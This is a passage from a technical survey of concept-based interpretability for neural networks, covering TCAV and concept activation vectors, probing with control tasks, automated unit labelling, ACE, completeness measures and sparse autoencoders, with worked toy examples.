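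Even a good direction can mislead if one relies too heavily on moderate values. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) read concept directions in transformers token by token, where a token is a piece of text or a patch of an image. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the reading for "person" was fairly high although there was no person. Across a dataset of materials and surfaces, at most about 40% of the tokens belonging to a concept had readings above the cutoff for the top 2% of readings from pictures without it. But most pictures with the concept contained at least one token above that cutoff.

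Detecting a concept from only its most extreme tokens worked better than averaging over all tokens. On COCO photographs, this raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, from 0.67 to 0.83. Including readings below the concept's top 5% to 10% made detection worse. Network dissection's strict threshold for units has a similar justification and the same drawback of ignoring weaker readings.

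### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, built a dataset of simple coloured and textured shapes to study how correlated concepts affect CAVs. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shape was. They trained a separate network on each version.

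The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. The CAV for "red" also pointed away from blue and green, so it partly meant "not blue and not green".

Even the small similarity in the second network was enough to affect TCAV. For the class "striped triangles", the scores for "striped" and "triangle" were high, as they should be, but so was the score for "red", which is irrelevant to the class. The network recognized all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, which would be surprising if it could recognize only red ones. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for "red" is misleading. They are probably right, but a network can classify every picture correctly and still give red a little weight, and TCAV counts a tiny positive effect as much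 as a large one.

Their medical example is more worrying because nothing looks wrong at first. They trained a ResNet50 to detect melanoma and computed CAVs for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular blood vessels. With random skin pictures as negatives, the CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate. With pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. Even so, the TCAV scores agreed across layers and made medical sense, since irregular features counted towards a melanoma prediction.

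But in the second set of CAVs, opposite concepts often had the most similar directions. "Regular vessels" was closest to "irregular vessels", with a cosine similarity of 0.11, and its similarity to every other concept was zero or negative. The two concepts shared a negative set, the pictures without visible vessels, so both CAVs may partly have represented the presence of vessels. The pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of scores could be interpreted, though many readers would have accepted the scores as confirmation that the network reasons like a doctor.

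The simplest remedy is to compare the CAV with those of related and opposite concepts before computing any TCAV scores. A relative CAV, trained on regular against irregular vessels, would at least be based on the intended comparison. If two concepts always occur together in the available pictures, though, no classifier can separate them, and the analyst needs new pictures.

### Different layers and positions

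A CAV belongs to one layer, and its counterpart in the next layer is usually not equivalent. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding the first in its layer has exactly the same effect downstream as adding the second in the later layer. If *f* computes the later layer from the earlier one, this requires

*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂

for every activation vector *a*. The step *v*₁ must therefore always produce the same change, wherever it starts. A ReLU already breaks this rule, because raising its input by 1 raises the output by 1 if the input was 2, but not at all if it was −3. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the condition can hold only if *f* is a linear function plus one that repeats itself exactly every *v*₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form.

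CAVs for "striped" from two neighbouring layers of ResNet-50 were more consistent with each other than random vectors were, but far from equivalent. TCAV scores from different layers can therefore conflict. In a network trained on artificial shapes, the concept "cross" seemed to count towards the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although a probe could identify shapes with over 93% accuracy in both.

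To see how common this is, they counted the layers where the TCAV score exceeded the average score of random CAVs. For ResNet-50, with 16 concepts and 6 classes, the layers split evenly in 2% of cases, and at least a quarter of them disagreed with the majority in 14%. For the artificial shapes, the figures were 5.5% and 23%. Most results are thus fairly stable across layers, but testing a single layer can't show whether a particular result is. Disagreement doesn't mean that one layer is wrong, since a later layer may represent a different aspect of stripes.

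A convolutional layer's CAV can depend on position because it usually has a separate weight for each channel at each place in the picture. If the example pictures show stripes only on the left, the CAV represents "stripes on the left". A map of the length of the CAV's weights at each position shows this. In the melanoma network, the map for "dark borders" had large values only along the top edge. Flipping the example pictures at random made the CAV more accurate but hardly changed the map.

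Nicolson and colleagues also used this property to show that a network treats the left and right sides of an image differently. The network had to recognize striped triangles on the left. The CAV for stripes on the left got a high TCAV score, while the CAV for stripes on the right often did no better than random CAVs. They see all three properties as reasons to check CAVs, not to abandon them.

### Different example pictures

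Ramaswamy and colleagues, who had found that network dissection's labels depend on the picture collection, made the same comparison for CAVs. They took 32 concepts that occur in two collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and computed a CAV from each for the same scene network. The CAVs from both collections detected their concepts fairly well, with a randomly chosen picture of the concept scoring higher than one without it more than 85% of the time on average. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

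The collections differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. But this may not explain the whole gap, because Schmalwasser and colleagues found that support vector machine CAVs vary a good deal even when only the random pictures change. Comparing CAVs from two halves of one collection would show how much of the difference comes from noise. Whatever the cause, a CAV from one collection is a poor guide to what a CAV from another would give.

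Ramaswamy and colleagues also question explaining a class by concepts that are harder to detect than the class itself. One of their explanations for "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a linear classifier to learn than "bathroom". If the network recognized bathrooms by first finding a bathtub, we would expect "bathtub" to be easier to learn. They recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. This may be too strict, because several unreliable clues can be reliable in combination, but their result is a good reason to report how well a classifier can detect each concept.

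TCAV results vary from run to run partly because the random examples change. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same test might give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They found that using more random examples makes the CAV more stable, but often not the TCAV score. This held for images, text, tables and networks that combine images with text. It is therefore better to average TCAV scores over several smaller runs, but to put all the random examples into one large run when the CAV itself will be used, for example to remove a bias. Their mathematical analysis keeps the concept examples fixed, so it covers how stable a CAV is but not whether it represents the right concept; for example, a "horse" CAV can be perfectly stable even if it detects pasture.

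### Altered examples and audits

Someone who controls the examples can also change the result deliberately. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) made small changes to the concept pictures without changing the network. These changes could make scales appear unimportant for recognizing snakes under TCAV, or corgis appear important for recognizing honeycombs. The strength of the effect varied with the concept, class and layer. The changes also disrupted another method that relies on linear probes, and some worked on networks with a different architecture.

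The choice of negative examples is also a weak point. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that this choice is rather arbitrary but can strongly affect the CAV. They also show that, in the worst case, someone who manipulates the CAV can push the TCAV scores of several classes in chosen directions.

The choice of example pictures matters most in audits. A company might use TCAV to show that its network is not sensitive to a protected characteristic, such as race. If the company also supplied the example pictures, the result is weak evidence, because even an honest but unlucky choice could hide the sensitivity. An auditor should collect both the positive and the negative examples independently, keep the original files and repeat the test with a second set. Brown and Kvinge call the concept examples a single point of failure and argue that safety-critical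 uses need to protect the interpretation process as well as the network. TCAV's significance test does not protect against altered examples, because they can shift the score in every run.

### Does the network contain the concept, and does it use it?

Apart from the question of what a direction means, a powerful enough probe may learn the task by itself. For example, a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on could have high accuracy simply because it has memorized that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this problem in language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

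*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the two steps for building a control task. First, give every distinct word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might become an adjective. Then relabel the whole text accordingly, with the same label each time a word occurs. A new probe of the same type learns these labels. Since they have no linguistic meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. The selectivity of the probe is

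selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity suggests that a probe's accuracy comes from the activations rather than the probe's capacity to memorize. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for labelling parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is a good argument for simple probes.

Control tasks have drawn several objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, which makes the control unusually easy for a probe that memorizes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 percentage points below its score on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other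 experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. They may well contain it indirectly, because activations that identify a word also identify its label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of comparing accuracies. A probe that has to memorize the labels needs a longer description than one that finds a simple pattern, even if both are equally accurate.

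Researchers still use control tasks, and the better ones test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it recover a correct answer. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

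Control tasks help to show whether a probe has found something present in the activations, but they can't confirm that it is the intended concept or that the network uses it. A horse probe that detects pasture would easily achieve high selectivity, because pasture is in the activations and random labels are much harder to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, is therefore too generous in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

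Removing a concept from a model's activations can test whether the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech and removed the direction it used from the activations. Other directions may still contain the property, so they repeated both steps until no linear classifier could find it, and then checked how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

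The toy layer from the beginning shows what one removal does. Its stripe direction is *v* = (1, 1, 0), and removing it replaces each activation vector *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v* / *v* · *v*) *v*

For the zebra, (3, 1, 0) becomes (1, −1, 0). The animal score is unit 1 minus unit 2, and the zebra score is twice unit 1 plus unit 2:

| Picture | Animal score, before | Animal score, after | Zebra score, before | Zebra score, after |
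|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Striped shirt | −2 | −2 | 5 | −1 |
| Horse | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Plain shirt | −2 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

The animal score is unchanged, so it doesn't depend on stripes, but the zebra score no longer separates zebras from horses, so it does depend on them.

In BERT, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property did not predict how much removing that property affected the model's word predictions, which supports Belinkov's warning not to infer use from accuracy. Removal can also mislead, because it deletes anything that shares the removed directions. If a "horse" direction also encodes pasture, removing it will make a network that depends on grass look dependent on horses. If removal has no effect, the network may still use a non-linear trace of the concept. Neither removal nor TCAV shows whether the explanation helps anyone.

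### Checks for a claim about a concept direction

- State whether the claim is that the concept is present, that the network uses it or that the explanation helps people. Accuracy can support only the first.
- Compute the direction both as a difference in means and with a classifier on rescaled activations. If the conclusion changes, find out which correlated property is responsible.
- Test the probe on examples without the concept's usual surroundings, and compare it with an untrained network and with a control task aimed at the most likely shortcut.
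- Compare the direction with those of related and opposite concepts.
- Repeat the analysis with independently collected positive and negative examples, and report the spread between runs.
- Report several layers, including those that disagree, and check whether the direction depends on position.
- For a claim about use, change or remove the direction and report the size of the effect next to that of random directions.
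- For an audit, have someone other than the developer choose the examples and keep the originals.
- For a claim that the explanation helps, measure whether people do a task better with it than without it.

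## Can concepts be found without a person listing them first?

Network dissection and TCAV can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. Later researchers tried to remove this limit. Some still studied individual units but had a model write a description of each one. Others had an algorithm pick out directions in a layer, then worked out what those directions meant.

### Captions for units

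Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, treated labelling as a captioning problem. For each unit, they collected the 15 pictures that activated it most and marked the regions where it was most active. Crowd workers described what the regions had in common. The team did this for 20,000 units from seven image networks, with three workers per unit, and trained a captioning network on the 60,000 descriptions. The resulting system, MILAN, can describe units that no person has looked at.

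The likeliest caption is often a vague one, so MILAN corrects for how common a description is. For a set of regions *E*, it looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

The first term measures how likely a person is to describe these regions with *d*, and the second measures how likely a person is to use *d* for any unit. The weight λ is 0.2. For example, "animals" might have a probability of 0.10 for a unit's regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.08 and 0.001. Their scores are −1.70 and −1.14, so the more specific description scores higher even though it is slightly less likely for those regions.

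MILAN's descriptions agreed better with human ones than network dissection's labels did on networks left out of the training data. For similarity in meaning to the human descriptions, MILAN scored 0.38 and network dissection 0.24 on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. On a ResNet trained on scenes, the scores were 0.31 and 0.22. MILAN also made some odd mistakes on unfamiliar material, such as giving the description "noodle dishes" to a unit that people associated with food, instruments and yellow and green animals.

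Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions could be used to improve a network. They trained a ResNet18 on pictures from ten classes, with the class name written in a corner of half the pictures, and tested it on pictures with a random name in the corner. Accuracy was 58.8%. Of the 1,024 units they examined, MILAN described about 300 with words such as "text" or "letter", and deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting units without regard to the descriptions raised it by less than one point. They had used some of the pictures with random names to decide how many units to delete, and without those pictures the gain was 3.1 points. That is still decent evidence that the descriptions identified units the network was using.

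### CLIP-Dissect

MILAN needs people to write its training data. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided this with CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into vectors, so that a picture ends up close to a text that describes it. Their method has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to compute how well each word in a list fits each picture in an unlabelled collection.
2. Run the same pictures through the network under study and record each unit's average activation on each picture.
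3. Give each unit the word that best fits the pictures that activate it.

There is still a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words. But adding a word requires no labeling, whereas adding a concept to Broden means outlining it by hand in many pictures.

The rule in step 3 resembles MILAN's. The score of a word *t* for a unit is

Σ log[1 + *m*(*x*)(*p*(*t* | *x*) − 1)] − λ log *p*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t* | *x*) is the probability CLIP assigns to the word *t* for picture *x*, and *m*(*x*) measures how certain it is that *x* belongs among the unit's top pictures. A picture contributes log *p*(*t* | *x*) if *m*(*x*) is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Oikarinen and Weng let *m* fall from 0.998 for the top picture to 0.97 for the hundredth and set it to 0 for all others. Each label therefore depends on 100 pictures and, like any label based on top pictures, can be too broad.

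Oikarinen and Weng measured accuracy on the last layer of a classifier, where the right label for a unit is the name of its class. For a ResNet-50 with a thousand classes, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 95% of units using ImageNet photographs, but only 46% using small photographs from a different collection, CIFAR-100. On 267 units of a scene network, it got 58% right, compared with 44% for network dissection, which had access to hand-made labels. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs, but CLIP-Dissect still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units using it, presumably because CLIP ranks other animals by how much they resemble each breed.

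Each last-layer unit has one known function, so these figures are weak evidence about hidden units. For 500 randomly chosen units, the descriptions were a good match 65.5% of the time on average. The method also ignores where in the picture a unit is active, and it can't do better than CLIP on specialized material such as astronomical images. But it is fast. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took four minutes, compared with 55 for MILAN and over four hours for network dissection.

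### Language models that label units

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) brought automatic labelling to text. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarize in *Automated Interpretability*, one language model receives passages with the unit's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what the unit responds to. A model given only the explanation then predicts the unit's activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Because correlation ignores overall scale, the predictions need to match the pattern of activations but not their exact values.

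OpenAI released explanations written and scored by GPT-4 for every unit in the older model GPT-2. It reported that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores improved when a more capable model wrote the explanations, when GPT-4 had to think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanation, and when the model being explained had a different activation function. The last result suggests that some of the low scores were due to the units themselves, many of which may be polysemantic and have no good short explanation.

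*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations more strictly. It checked whether each unit was active on all texts about the concept and on no others, and whether the unit carried the concept's effect on the model's output. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the units they described showed little or no causal effect. The high error rates are unsurprising, because hardly any unit in any network would pass an "all and only" test. The lack of causal effect is more damaging, because a plausible label may be useless for predicting what happens when someone changes the unit.

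More recently, language models have often been used to label the entries of sparse autoencoders (explained later in this section). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, follow a procedure from 2025. A small language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate an entry and writes a description of the entry. A second copy of the model reads 100 new passages, 50 that activate the entry to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing gives 0.5.

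Labels that are too broad can easily score well when the negatives are random passages. Suppose an entry is active only on texts about tennis, which make up 0.1% of the data, and the label is "sport", which fits 2%. Only about one of the 50 random passages will be about another sport, so the label scores around 0.99. Yet in the full data, the entry is inactive on 95% of the texts about sport. Negatives from closely related topics would expose this.

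*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies a similar test to a model that handles both pictures and text, with only five top examples per description. In early results, showing the labelling model heatmaps of the studied model's attention raised the F1 score by about 0.2. *ADAG* (2026) uses two descriptions of each unit, one of the text that activates it and one of the next tokens it makes more or less likely. The second is a sensible addition because it describes what the unit does. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues that earlier methods cannot establish whether a unit encodes the concept in its label, and makes verification a separate step.

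### Discovering concepts from pieces of pictures

A better description doesn't help if the concept lies along a direction that matches no unit. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, therefore looked for groups of similar activations and used them as concepts for TCAV. Their method, ACE, works on one class at a time:

1. Cut pictures of the class into segments, such as a wheel or a patch of road.
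2. Run the segments through a trained image network and cluster them by their activations in one layer.
3. Remove segments that don't resemble the rest of their cluster, and drop concepts that appear too rarely.
4. Use each remaining cluster as the concept examples for TCAV, and rank the clusters by TCAV score.

*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, takes 50 pictures of a class by default and divides each one three separate times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It then sorts the resulting segments, about 7,250 in total, into 10 clusters.

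In Ghorbani and colleagues' example, nearly every picture of a police van contains asphalt, so segments of asphalt form a cluster. A patch of grass that appears in a single picture doesn't, and ACE discards it. ACE can therefore reveal that a network recognizes police vans partly by the road, which an analyst might never have thought to test. But it would also discard a rare concept that is decisive in the few pictures where it occurs. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the segmentation, the clustering and how the network measures similarity between segments. A person still has to look at each cluster and decide what it represents.

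### Are the concepts enough?

A list of concepts with high TCAV scores may still omit most of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed measuring how well a set of concepts can stand in for the layer. They read each input's activations along the concept directions, discard everything else, and train a small network to turn these readings back into activations. The rest of the original network then makes its prediction from those. The completeness of the set is

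(accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 70% of the time. Completeness is then (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. Yeh and colleagues search for directions with high completeness, and their method also favors directions that people can interpret.

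To divide the credit, they use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much a concept adds over all the orders in which the concepts can be added. Suppose wheels alone reach 0.50, windows alone 0.35 and both together 0.75. Wheels add 0.50 if they come first and 0.40 if they come second, so their share is the average, 0.45. Windows add 0.35 or 0.25, so their share is 0.30, and the two shares sum to 0.75.

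Completeness shows that the concepts contain enough information to make the predictions, but the original network may combine that information differently. The small network that rebuilds the activations could also do some of the computation itself. A large enough set of random directions would score well too, so the search also has to favour interpretable ones.

### One formula for several methods

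These methods look quite different, but most of them solve versions of one problem. Fel, Boutin and colleagues made this point in 2023 in *A holistic approach to unifying automatic concept extraction and concept importance estimation*, and Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, build on it. Put the activations of *n* inputs in a matrix *A* with one row per input and one column per unit. Then look for two matrices such that

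*A* ≈ *UV*

Each of the *k* rows of *V* is a concept direction, and each row of *U* lists how much of every concept the corresponding input contains. The usual aim is to make the sum of squared differences between *A* and *UV* small. What distinguishes the methods is mainly what they allow *U* and *V* to be:

| Method | Amounts, *U* | Directions, *V* |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-means clustering, as in ACE | One 1 in each row, otherwise 0 | Averages of the clusters |
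| Principal component analysis | Any values | Perpendicular to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorization, as in CRAFT | No negative values | No negative values |
| Sparse autoencoder | Few non-zero values, none negative, computed by a learned encoder | Any, usually more than there are units |

Yeh and colleagues' method also learns directions, but it evaluates them by the network's predictions rather than by their distance from *A*.

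CRAFT, a 2023 method by Fel, Picard and colleagues, applies non-negative matrix factorization to the activations of small patches from pictures of one class. If a concept seems to mix several things, the analyst can repeat the factorization in an earlier layer, where they may still be separate.

A very small example shows how much the constraints matter. Take three patches and a layer with three units:

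| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra hide | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Meadow | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Zebra behind grass | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With two concepts and no negative values, the solution is easy to find by hand. The zebra hide is zero in unit 3 and the meadow is zero in unit 1, so neither can contain any of the other. Each must be a concept on its own, which gives the directions (1, 1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1, 2) for grass. The third row is the sum of these two directions, so the amounts are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and *UV* equals *A* exactly. Apart from rescaling, no other pair of non-negative directions reproduces *A* exactly.

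*k*-means puts each patch in exactly one cluster. The meadow and the zebra behind grass are closest to each other, so they share a cluster whose average is (0.5, 1.5, 2). Both patches are then treated as the same thing, and the stripes in the third patch are lost.

Without the constraints, the directions (1, 2, 2) and (1, 0, −2), with amounts (1, 1), (½, −½) and (1, 0), also reproduce *A* exactly. But the first direction stands for stripes and grass together, and the second for stripes minus grass. The constraints, rather than the exact fit, therefore determine the concepts, and they are only as good as the assumption behind them. Non-negative factorization is reasonable if concepts add up and never cancel. Even then, it gives a unique answer here only because the data include pure examples of both concepts. If zebras always stood in grass, it could not reliably separate stripes from grass.

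### Sparse autoencoders

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard form of the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. For an activation vector *x*, it computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

The first line, the encoder, gives the amounts *z*, which are one row of *U*. The second, the decoder, adds up the concept directions in those amounts to rebuild the activations, so the columns of *W*_d are the rows of *V*. Training minimizes

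‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*ⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error, as before, and the second is a penalty that keeps most of the amounts at zero. Doubling the length of every direction and halving every amount would shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so a common remedy is to fix all directions at length 1. A newer type, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and keeps only the *k* largest amounts for each input.

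The dictionary, or list of directions, is much larger than in ACE or CRAFT. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) used an SAE with 6,144 entries for a layer of 768 units in a news classifier, and allowed 8 entries to be active on any one token. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 entries for a layer of 2,304 units in the language model Gemma-2-2B. If the layer stores more concepts than it has units, as in superposition, such a dictionary could in principle give each concept its own entry, which a factorization with fewer directions than units could not do.

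The other change is the encoder. Non-negative matrix factorization needs another round of fitting to find the amounts for each new input, but an SAE computes them in one step. This makes it practical to process enormous amounts of data. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens. The dictionary also covers everything the layer processes, whereas ACE and CRAFT produce a separate set of concepts for each class. Researchers also use the dictionary's directions to steer language models.

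The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn a separate direction for a combination of concepts it already represents. In the zebra example, with directions of length 1, "zebra behind grass" contains 1.41 of stripes and 2.24 of grass, so its penalty is 3.65λ. An SAE with room for a third entry could give the combination (1, 2, 2) its own direction. The patch would then need only that entry, in an amount of 3, for a penalty of 3λ. The extra entry contains no new information, but training favours it whenever the combination is common enough. The same applies to any two concepts that often occur together, because the length of a sum is never greater than the sum of the lengths.

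### Is there one right dictionary?

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find "canonical units", which they define as a unique and complete set of units that cannot be split further. They first compared SAE dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 entries in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 entries, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

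To test whether entries could be split, they trained a second SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 entries. This split the entry for "Einstein" into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of smaller SAEs, which is consistent with larger dictionaries filling up with combinations, as in the zebra example.

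The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, however. It's also debatable whether an entry is defective because it can be split. People use "Einstein" as a concept without breaking it into "German" and "scientist", and the combined entry is more useful to an analyst who wants to know when a model refers to Einstein. Leask and colleagues accept that SAEs may still be useful, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, but the penalty would probably still lead to combinations in an SAE with more entries.

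Retraining an SAE can also change its dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, as evidence that SAEs are sensitive to their random starting values. An entry that appears in only one of several runs is weak evidence of a concept in the model.

### Comparison with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. They began with artificial data, where the correct dictionary is known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE on these vectors, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

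When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variance. One of them had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

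So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. It is less clear how often this happens in language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that their artificial data were easier than real activations because the directions occurred independently. But their data also had only 100 dimensions, which made the task harder because active directions interfere with each other much more in a smaller space. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.02 in 2,304.

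For real language models nobody knows the right directions, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions. In the first, the decoder's directions are random and training can't change them. In the second, the encoder's weights are random and fixed. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions start at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. The main results for Gemma-2-2B were:

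| Test | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | not given | above 0.7 for about 30% of entries |
| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.70 | not given | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

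(The rows come from different types of SAE and different limits on active entries, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped versions match ordinary SAEs. This overstates the results for the fully frozen versions, which did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The claim rests mostly on the soft-frozen version, whose directions are not really random. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that starting point, and training can turn this component in any perpendicular direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that leaves many different directions that training could learn.

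The result for detecting concepts is harder to dismiss, because on that task the fixed random directions did as well as the learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of entries, some will separate positive from negative reviews, for example, reasonably well by chance. A matching entry is therefore poor evidence that the SAE has discovered the concept, unless it matches the concept better than the best entry from a random dictionary of the same size.

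The researchers describe their paper as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They suggest including the handicapped versions in future evaluations, since a new type of SAE that clearly outperforms them would have much better support.

### Entries that are inactive when they should be active

Even an entry with a sensible description can be unreliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether entries of TopK SAEs stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They focused on rare entries, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, because people build large dictionaries mainly to capture finer distinctions.

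When the SAE allowed 128 entries to be active at once instead of 32, the probability that a rare entry survived rewording fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. The size of the dictionary made little difference. Reconstruction improved as the limit on active entries rose, so choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would mean choosing less reliable rare entries. Huang and colleagues found that many rare entries only just make it into the top *k*, and a small change in the activations pushes them out. An extra training objective that keeps them above their closest competitors raised survival by 8.8 percentage points. Some of the remaining losses may be legitimate, because an entry that represents a particular word should become inactive when rewording removes that word.

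Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, studied a related problem called absorption in SAEs for images. A picture with a tennis racket should activate both the "tennis" entry and the "tennis racket" entry. But the sparsity penalty is lower when only the specific entry activates, so the general one may be inactive or only weakly active on those pictures. An analyst who relied on the "tennis" entry to find every tennis picture would then miss some of the most obvious ones. Grandien and colleagues found that both complete and partial absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies they examined.

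### What a completeness guarantee covers

Kůr and colleagues prove a more reassuring result, which applies to any method with an encoder and a decoder. If the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly, the rest of the network receives the same input as before and must give the same output. If the reconstruction is only approximate, the error in the output is at most

*L* × reconstruction error

where *L* is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in its input. Both errors are root mean squares over the inputs. The bound also limits completeness error, which is the error that would remain if one could choose the best possible way of computing the output from the concepts.

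In the zebra example, suppose the zebra score is twice unit 1 plus unit 2, so that *L* is √5, or about 2.24. The *k*-means solution replaces "zebra behind grass", (1, 2, 2), with (0.5, 1.5, 2), which is 0.71 away. The bound therefore limits the error in the score to 1.58. The actual error is 1.5, as the score falls from 4 to 2.5.

With the stripes and grass directions there is no error, and the score splits between the two concepts. One unit of stripes contributes 2 + 1 = 3 and one unit of grass contributes 1, for a total of 4. Removing the stripes lowers the score by exactly 3. Kůr and colleagues show that the score always splits this way if the decoder and the rest of the network are linear apart from constant offsets. Three common ways of measuring a concept's contribution then give the same answer: adding it to an empty input, removing it from the full one, and multiplying its amount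 by the gradient.

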